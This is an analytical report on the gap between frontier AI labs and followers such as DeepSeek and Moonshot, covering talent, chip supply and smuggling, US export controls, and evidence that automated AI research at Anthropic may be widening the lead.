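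Lambert toured most of the leading Chinese laboratories in the spring of 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he argues that they are well suited to following quickly. Much of improving a model consists of small, unglamorous changes, and he found the students willing to make them without insisting that their own ideas go into the final version. Researchers often move between companies, so methods spread. The labs were desperate for more Nvidia chips, and they often built their own training tasks because the data they could buy in China was poor.

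Lambert's hosts had reasons to make a good impression. He told Shao that two to four communications or operations staff typically sat in on the meetings, and another visitor on the trip warned readers in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* to bear the hosts' motives in mind. An employee of one of the laboratories replied to Lambert's article that rivalry between the companies is real but hidden from visitors, and doubted that a strong engineering culture would be enough to build superintelligence. That doubt is more about whether the laboratories can lead than whether they can catch up. Lambert's account supports it, since some technical leaders in China told him they doubted that a more inventive research culture would develop soon.

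Epoch AI calculates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. It suspects that this is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Yang is an important exception, and a follower needs only a few such people if they can train others.

Among the top researchers, differences in pay exaggerate differences in skill. Epoch AI puts the pay of superstar researchers at over $30 million a year. It attributes this to the size of the market, because a slightly better researcher can improve a model with a billion users, and a laboratory short of chips can't make up for poor judgement by hiring more people to run experiments. These researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that a rival has not run. Meta was paying partly for that knowledge, which loses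 value as the frontier advances.

Staff movement may spread knowledge less widely than it once did. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades and found that the best-paid 1% of scientists who publish from within industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more, and they increasingly join large established firms. Newcomers can still hire these researchers, but have fewer of their papers to learn from.

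### The entrants who drop out of the record

Companies that fail to catch up usually leave little evidence. Inflection and Adept had both raised large sums but had not matched the frontier when Microsoft and Amazon, respectively, absorbed their teams in 2024. Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded startup led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, still had no model to test in July 2026. None of the three appears in a series of measured lags.

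Including startups that failed to catch up raises the typical time, by a rough count. DeepSeek, xAI and Moonshot came within six months of the frontier after about one and a half, two and three years, a median of two years. Adding Inflection and Adept, which never got there, raises the median to three years. If Mistral is also more than six months behind, only three of six have succeeded and the median is no longer defined. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are too young to count as failures, so a statistician would record only that they had not caught up by their present age.

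This list is too short for a reliable estimate, and it leaves out companies that closed before anyone outside the industry had heard of them. Some of the successes were also close to failing. Lambert told Shao that one Chinese laboratory had spent so long on a single pre-training run that he wondered whether the company would have survived a failed run. If the company had closed, the record might now be missing an example of fast catch-up.

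Measuring from a newcomer's founding date makes catching up look even faster, because founders bring years of experience. A state that starts without such people has to train or recruit them first. The table counts a newcomer as close to the frontier if it lags by less than six months.

| Entrant | Start | Resources | Lag, and when | Time to come within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Hedge-fund backing; limited access to chips | 4.3 months, January 2025; 8.5 months, April 2026 | About 1.5 years |
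| xAI | 2023 | About 550,000 chips in one cluster by 2026 | Under 3 months, July 2025 | About 2 years |
| Moonshot | Early 2023 | About $3.8 billion raised before Kimi K3; about 300 staff | 4.4 months, July 2026 | About 3 years |
| Meta, after Llama 4 | April 2025 | Ample chips; alleged $100 million pay packages | 2 months, April 2026 | 1 year |
| Amazon | Adept deal, 2024 | Ample chips and money | Just under 6 months, December 2026 | About 2.5 years |
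| Mistral | 2023 | Trillion-parameter model | Over 3 months, December 2026 | Unknown |
| United Arab Emirates (K2-Horizon) | Earlier K2 model, 2025 | About 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Roughly 9 to 13 months, September 2026 | Not yet |
| South Korea (A.X K2) | A.X K1, December 2025 | 512 chips for about 70 days | Probably over 12 months, August 2026 | Not yet |
| Inflection and Adept | 2022 | Large venture funding | Absorbed in 2024 | Never |

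## How much compute can followers get, and do export controls lengthen the lag?

A follower needs chips as well as researchers and other laboratories' papers. It can buy chips with the exporting country's permission, make its own, rent them in foreign data centres or buy smuggled ones. Chinese developers get computing power in all four ways, and American export controls now restrict all of them.

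Analysts add up different chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. A chip that does half as many operations per second as an H100 counts as half an H100. The measure leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, which also affect how much useful work a cluster does.

### Where China's computing power comes from

At the end of 2025, China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, out of about 22 million worldwide, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 into China, about 3% of the world's stock. Its other figures imply that about 1.2 million came from legal imports and Chinese factories. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records similarly indicate that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since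 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

Chinese companies also use chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes these and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | Period | H100-equivalents | Range or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | Through 2025 | About 1.2 million | No range published |
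| Smuggled chips | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Huawei's production | 2026 | 880,000 | At most 6% of Nvidia's output |
| Licensed Nvidia H200s | December 2025 to November 2026 | About 40,000 | Just under 1 million allowed |
| Chips rented abroad | Before the November 2026 rule | Unknown | 670,000 to about 9 million |

**Domestic chips** come mainly from Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations per second as an H100, so Huawei's total output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents.

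The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. About 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory, either stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, so they are better suited to processing users' prompts than to training. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

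Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, partly because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300, the B300 provides 3.4 times as many operations per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. Chinese chips are therefore a better substitute for Nvidia's in serving users, which often depends on bandwidth, than in training.

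**Licensed imports** have been far smaller than the rules allow. In December 2025 the US government began to permit sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip with the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make that year. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would exceed what China could produce until at least 2028. But Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 had arrived by November 2026.

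China's own import policy may be part of the reason. When the US lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. Forecasters who assumed that China would buy every chip the US allowed it to buy would have overestimated its computing power.

**Offshore rental** is the least certain source, because cloud providers don't publish how much Chinese customers use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and about nine million H100-equivalents. The low end fits the other estimates best. Adding it to the 1.9 million in China gives about 2.5 million, close to ChinaTalk's figure. Smuggled and rented chips would then make up just over half of the computing power Chinese companies use, while Grunewald puts their share at almost half.

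**Smuggled chips** are also hard to count, and the evidence for 2026 conflicts. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg interview in which a researcher said smuggling appeared to peak between late 2024 and mid-2025 and then decline, though smugglers may just have hidden it better. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026 alone. At the prices in the largest case in Epoch AI's data, that would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025. The trade figures include ordinary servers, but the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server suggests that many contained AI chips.

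Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. At a Senate hearing in early December 2026, he testified that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, but maintained that Nvidia had broken no trade laws (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the testimony, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion.

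The amount of smuggling affects whether China is falling behind in chips. Nvidia's output in 2026 is enough to double the world's stock, so China would have to add about 1.9 million H100-equivalents to keep its share. Huawei and the licensed H200s supply about 0.9 million of that. Smuggling has made up most of the difference if the SemiAnalysis figure is right. But if smuggling has declined, China's share has fallen a good deal this year, unless other Chinese chipmakers have made up the shortfall.

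### What a single developer can use

China's chips are divided among many companies, so national totals are a poor guide to how much compute any one laboratory has. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu are much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance, so this comparison overstates the gap between the two countries' best-equipped developers. Still, all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. That was less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

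The leaders' computing power is also growing faster than the world's total. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Chinese developers have less money to keep up, since the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The largest clusters differ just as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch projects that the site will reach 141,000 by early 2028.

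Yet one training run takes only a small part of China's total. In training, an H100 typically does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. The number of chips needed for a 90-day run is the model's training compute divided by that amount:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of the chips in China at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
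| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,000 | 1.1% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 9% |

The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and a laboratory usually needs much more compute for its experiments than for the final training run. Still, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about twice Horinger's capacity, and a government could assemble that much by making companies pool their chips. China's latent capability is therefore greater than the chip supply of any one Chinese company suggests. The difference would matter most in a crash programme, when the state could put one project ahead of commercial customers.

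Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If each chip has half the computing power of an H100, the cluster could in principle match GPT-5's training compute in under three months, but it would actually take longer because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and large clusters are hard to keep running.

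### The American rules in December 2026

The US government first restricted exports of advanced AI chips as a class in 2022. It has since tightened the rules several times and loosened them at least twice.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and extends them to more chips |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights, but the government announces in May that it won't enforce the rule |
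| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China, until the government lifts this restriction in July |
| December 2025 | The government allows licensed sales of the H200 |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad and formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The November rule covers renting chips abroad. Earlier controls applied to exports of the hardware but not to remote use, so a Chinese company that couldn't import an Nvidia chip could generally rent the same chip in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the existing restrictions.

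According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to customers from other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that work together as one system count together towards the threshold.

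In 90 days, 760 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is as much as the Emirati team used to train K2-Horizon, but less than a twentieth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. So a Chinese company can still rent enough compute without a licence to train a modest model or run experiments, but not nearly enough for a frontier training run.

Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Followers in those countries may find it harder to build their own models, even if they have no ties to China.

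Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, within weeks, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and banks put loans for data centres there on hold. They add that one gap remains, because Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

### From fewer chips to a longer lag

A lab with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer improvements and takes longer to settle on a design. It then trains a smaller model or finishes the planned one later. After release, it has fewer chips to serve customers, so it has to raise prices or limit use, which leaves it less money for the next model.

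Export controls take time to have an effect, partly because old chips keep working. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, went from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and invested roughly $180 million in two data centres. High-Flyer made these purchases before the 2022 controls and could keep using the chips after they took effect.

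But an old stock soon becomes a small share of the total. Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows equally fast, a follower that starts with 10% of it and can't buy more has 4% after one year and 1.6% after two, so an export control may have a large effect later even if it shows none in its first year.

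We can use the earlier formula for how many months distillation saves to roughly estimate how many months export controls add. If a follower's compute falls by a factor of k relative to the leader's, its lag grows by 12 · ln(k) / ln(G) months, where G is again the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year.

Suppose the new rule and better enforcement cut off all rented and smuggled chips at once, so that Chinese compute halves (k = 2). Afterwards the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year while China's only doubles, about as fast as Huawei's production grew in 2026, so k grows by a further factor of 2.5 a year. Starting from the three-month lag of December 2026, the lag would develop as follows:

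| | If efficiency grows tenfold a year (G = 50) | If efficiency grows threefold a year (G = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Added by losing half the compute | 2.1 months | 3.1 months |
| Added by each year of slower growth | 2.8 months | 4.1 months |
| Lag after one year | 7.9 months | 10.1 months |
| Lag after two years | 10.7 months | 14.2 months |

These are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because no government is likely to stop every smuggled chip, and a lab short of chips can move some from serving customers to training. The calculation also leaves out copying. In Gan's model, where most of the follower's progress comes from the leader, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds little more than a month to its 12-month catch-up time.

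### The case for controls and the case against

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on Chinese-American competition, makes the most ambitious claim. It argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped smuggling, offshore access and unauthorised distillation. On the assumptions in the table, chip controls alone would barely produce the low end of that range by late 2028. Stopping distillation might add three to seven months, bringing the lead to 14 to 21 months, but only if enforcement is nearly perfect and Chinese laboratories find no substitutes. Anthropic competes with those laboratories for customers, so the policies it recommends would also benefit its business.

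Anthropic also points to Chinese executives who name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. Tang Jie of Zhipu said early in 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Such statements are better evidence than an American company's opinion, because a Chinese executive gains little by praising American controls, but they can also help a company ask its own government for support. Tang's remark was also a poor forecast for the rest of the year, when Moonshot matched Mythos 5 in hacking.

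In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that Chinese models "may fall behind" by up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, described the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine. Nine months is plausible by the calculation above, but it is a forecast. On 3 December, Raschka still measured a lag of about three months for open-weight models.

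Opponents of controls often cite Kimi K3. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that restricting chip sales gives American companies only a few years, because China has the talent and resources to develop its own chips. Rostoum adds that shutting authoritarian states out will convince them to build frontier AI without American input, and would prefer that the United States invest more at home and agree with China on testing standards and crisis hotlines.

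Rostoum concedes a good deal in that argument. A delay of a few years would be enormous when leaders are months ahead, and Rostoum also calls compute the deciding factor. The article also overstates Kimi K3's capability, describing it as equal to Anthropic's most advanced system when it was more than four months behind Claude Fable 5 on the ECI.

Supporters of controls explain Kimi K3 differently. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed by Froman (2026) in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand. Grunewald also reports that, according to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the filings. If these accounts are right, the controls had gaps, and Kimi K3 is weak evidence of what Moonshot could have built without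 those chips.

The controls may also push China to develop its own chips sooner, which would make the controls less effective in the long run. Alibaba has said that it will train its next model on Chinese chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its large semiconductor programmes years before the controls. Epoch AI's projections suggest that any such effect will be too small to close the gap by 2030, but they are much less informative about the decade after.

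### Why a steady lag fits both accounts

Between 2023 and 2025 the Chinese lag averaged seven months and showed no lasting trend. Supporters of export controls can argue that China would have caught up without them, while opponents can argue that copying kept the lag steady, as it does in Gan's model, and that chips made little difference. We can't tell from the lags alone who is right, because nobody has observed the same Chinese laboratories without controls.

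Epoch AI suggests, with little confidence, that the lag stayed steady because the compute gap did too. If so, export controls may have stopped the gap from closing, or smuggling and rental may have stopped it from growing. To tell which explanation is right, analysts would need to know how many chips each lab could use each month, including rented ones. Neither the labs nor the cloud providers publish this.

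The November rule offers a better test because it changed one input suddenly. Unfortunately, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened access to their models' outputs in the same season. Several comparisons could help to separate the two effects:

| Comparison | If chips are the main limit | If access to outputs is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratories and Western followers such as Mistral | The Chinese lag grows more | Both lags grow |
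| Chinese laboratories that rent abroad and those with enough chips at home | Those that rent abroad slow down more | Both slow down |
| New, larger base models and updates of existing ones | Large base models come late, while updates stay on schedule | Both come late |

The first comparison is the most useful because Mistral can buy chips freely but faces many of the same obstacles to distillation as Chinese companies. It is imperfect because American companies may watch Chinese customers more closely than French ones.

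Early signs fit a chip shortage somewhat better. Z.ai has delayed its large new model, GLM-5.5, but on 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model about a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. The Business Times reported that people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Tencent has also said its next model will be late. All these companies had an incentive to blame Washington, and one of the sources for Z.ai's delay also blamed the safeguards against distillation.

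Export controls may affect chip prices before they affect capability scores. An effective control should make chips scarcer inside China than elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that prices for controlled chips inside China have risen, while an index cited by The Business Times shows the rental price of Nvidia's B300 falling 7% between the end of October and 24 November. Two price movements over a few weeks are weak evidence, but if the difference keeps growing through 2027, it will be hard to argue that the controls have no effect.

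### What a measured lag can tell a policymaker

Export controls are better suited to keeping a government's own models ahead than to keeping a particular dangerous capability from a rival. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10- to 20-fold a year, a follower that loses half its compute reaches that capability only about three or four months later, and one that loses nine-tenths reaches it at most about a year later. The leader keeps advancing, so the lag behind the frontier can grow even as the follower gains one dangerous capability after another.

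The delay may still be worth having, because three months is long enough to fix many software flaws before attackers have an equally strong model. But a lag that grows from three months to nine does not show that the rival will never reach today's capabilities.

Chip controls also limit how widely a follower can use its models, which the lag doesn't measure. A developer can train a model once with a small share of the national chip stock, but it needs chips to serve every user for as long as it offers the service. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to return to its previous pace only in 2028. A country could therefore have a model three months behind the frontier and still lack the chips to run it for most of its companies, or to run thousands of copies on research. Governments concerned about economic or military use should track a rival's total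 chip stock as well as its best model's score, while those worried about a single secret project should pay more attention to how many chips the rival could bring together.

### China's own draft controls

Beijing may soon restrict what others can learn from Chinese labs. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and APIs. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

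The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. If officials apply it generously, it will hardly change how AI technology spreads. Strict licensing would first affect followers outside China, such as SK Telecom, which borrowed DeepSeek's designs for A.X K2, and Cursor, which built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. Without new Chinese releases, they would depend on weaker open-weight models like Amazon's Ergo. American laboratories would also have fewer Chinese methods to study, but they would lose less because they already lead.

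## Will AI that does AI research widen the gap?

Leading laboratories now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If this speeds up research, the laboratory with the best model improves fastest, and its next model speeds up its research further. The leader also has more chips, so it can run more copies of the model. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains so far were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It expected them to become game-changing within a few years, and warned that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap didn't.

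In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of Anthropic's October share prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) identifies self-improving AI as the core of the company's business plan. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't develop such AI.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose the leader is at 160 ECI points and has been gaining 14 a year, the frontier's recent speed, when automated research doubles its speed to 28. Two followers are six months behind, at 153. Follower A's speed also doubles, six months after the leader's. Follower B continues at 14 points a year.

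| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's score | A's score | A's gap and lag | B's score | B's gap and lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 153 | 7 points, 6 months | 153 | 7 points, 6 months |
| 6 | 174 | 160 | 14 points, 6 months | 160 | 14 points, 6 months |
| 12 | 188 | 174 | 14 points, 6 months | 167 | 21 points, 9 months |
| 24 | 216 | 202 | 14 points, 6 months | 181 | 35 points, 15 months |

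In the first six months the gap doubles, but both followers still lag by six months, because the lag compares them with scores the leader reached before it sped up. At that point, A needs six more months to reach the leader's score of 174, and B needs twelve. An analyst who tracked only the lag would not see this difference until later.

The effect is larger if research keeps accelerating. Gan's scenario uses a capability scale that runs from 0 (automated engineering) to 1 (superhuman science). The leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of that distance in about three months. By Gan's equation, a follower that stayed exactly six months behind would trail by 0.06 on this scale at the start, 0.20 after a year and 0.71 at the end.

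### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence that such a speed-up has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

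Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR placed the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, they found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

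Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR took no payment and was free to disclose that the redactions affected its conclusions, so its judgement is still more credible than a company's own statement.

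The true speed-up may be smaller. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. That figure matters more for followers, since they trail the whole frontier and not just one company. METR also acknowledges that the historical baseline may be unusually slow, since over half of it predates Anthropic's first reasoning model, released in February 2025. The frontier's speed had already more than doubled when reasoning models arrived, though Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) cautions that the measures showing this are concentrated in programming and mathematics. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration this large without AI doing much of the research, and followers copied the method behind reasoning models within months.

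Much of the acceleration is also invisible to outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. That explanation no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

### Forecasts of further acceleration

Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own threshold for accelerated progress is a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold requires as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one.

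On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when.

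In August Anthropic reported an acceleration below the twofold threshold, but METR calculated it as 1.97 from the numbers in the unredacted version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not.

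The AI Futures Project also published a forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the forecaster who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

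They infer from METR's report a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, which is consistent with attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Their methods then give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. METR's report was their biggest single source, so their forecast does not independently confirm it.

The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was only about 65% as fast as in the group's earlier scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. But in August 2026, the group's most aggressive model assigned a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up that the group now infers for November.

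### Does automation favour the leader?

The answer depends partly on whether ideas or experiments limit research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must help researchers to double the overall rate of progress. Capability depends on both training compute and efficiency, and AI's help with research speeds up only efficiency gains. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, efficiency has to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before (2 + ln 5/ln 10) to double the overall rate. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times.

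Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

research speed = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stayed the same, AI would have to multiply research labour about sevenfold (2.7²). Cotra raises this estimate to roughly tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, but METR (2026) had already warned in May that an earlier staff survey at the company was weak evidence, partly because people judge such speed-ups poorly. Output figures are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. A commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR noted that if half of the work was not coding and that half didn't speed up, code output could at most double. Either the other work has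 sped up as well, or much of the extra code is of little use.

By Cotra's formula, automation helps the leader more if it multiplies the leader's labour by a larger factor than the follower's. An equally skilled follower with a tenth of the experiment compute does research at 32% of the leader's speed (√0.1). If AI multiplies labour tenfold at both laboratories, the follower stays at 32%. If the leader's labour grows tenfold but the follower's only threefold, the follower's speed drops to 17% of the leader's, the same as if it had equal labour and 3% of the leader's compute. In Gan's model, that drop would lengthen the follower's catch-up time after a halt from eight or nine months to between nine and twelve.

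If experiments were the only limit on progress, extra AI labour wouldn't speed anyone up. The leader would keep its advantage in chips, but automation wouldn't add to it. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Followers can also automate their research. Any laboratory with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind the frontier in early December. Lifland and colleagues use an AI-driven research speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If the speed-up rose linearly between those dates, a model three months behind the frontier in November would still have provided a speed-up of about 1.45. A follower's main handicap may then be the number of copies it can run, since each copy uses chips that the laboratory also needs for experiments.

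### Keeping the best models inside

A leader can slow diffusion by using its strongest models for research and not releasing them. Epoch AI notes that followers can't easily distil a model that only the developer or a few selected customers can use. Withholding models also makes the published lag understate the real one. If a follower is always three months behind the best released model, and the leader extends its release delay from two months to six, the published lag stays at three months while the follower's lag behind the leader's best model grows from five months to nine. If the leader gains 28 points a year, the gap grows from about 12 points to 21.

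A leading company that holds its models back loses revenue that would help it buy chips, and doing so protects its lead only if nobody steals the models. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

The leading AI companies have recently disclosed a little more about their progress. OpenAI published the history of its *pre-training loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) followed with Anthropic's in December. Both companies were discussing how to slow development safely, but publishing these figures regularly would also give outsiders some view of models before release. The figures would not reflect any progress from reinforcement learning, which comes later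 in training.

### What lag figures could look like in 2027

The strongest argument for a widening gap is that the leader's advantage compounds. Each new model speeds up work on the next one, while the follower works with an older model on fewer chips. Export controls and tighter limits on access to model outputs may also weaken the follower.

The strongest argument for a stable lag comes from the past year. If the frontier becomes k times as fast and the follower does not speed up, then after t months an initial lag of L grows to

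lag = L/k + t(1 − 1/k)

once t is at least as long as L. Starting from four months in October 2025, the lag would have reached eight months a year later if the frontier had doubled its speed, or just over six if it had become 1.4 times as fast. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two to four months behind at launch, depending on the index. Moonshot must therefore have sped up too, perhaps because a faster leader gives followers more to copy. This is good evidence against a widening public gap so far, but Moonshot still had rented chips and easier access to rivals' outputs for most of that year.

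The table applies the formula to a follower three months behind in December 2026, and shows its position a year later.

| Speed of the released frontier in 2027 | Follower speeds up equally | Follower keeps its old speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year, as before | 3 months, 3.5 points | 3 months, 3.5 points |
| 1.4 times as fast | 3 months, 4.9 points | 5.6 months, 9.1 points |
| Twice as fast | 3 months, 7 points | 7.5 months, 17.5 points |

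A lag of seven or eight months in late 2027 would fit the argument that automated research widens the gap, but tighter chip controls could produce a similar lag. Comparing how fast each side improves would help to identify the cause. If it is automated research, the frontier should gain well over 14 points a year while followers roughly keep their pace. Tighter chip controls should slow followers down even if the frontier doesn't speed up. If leaders kept their fastest progress private, neither pattern would be visible, and the published lag could stay near three months while the real one grew.

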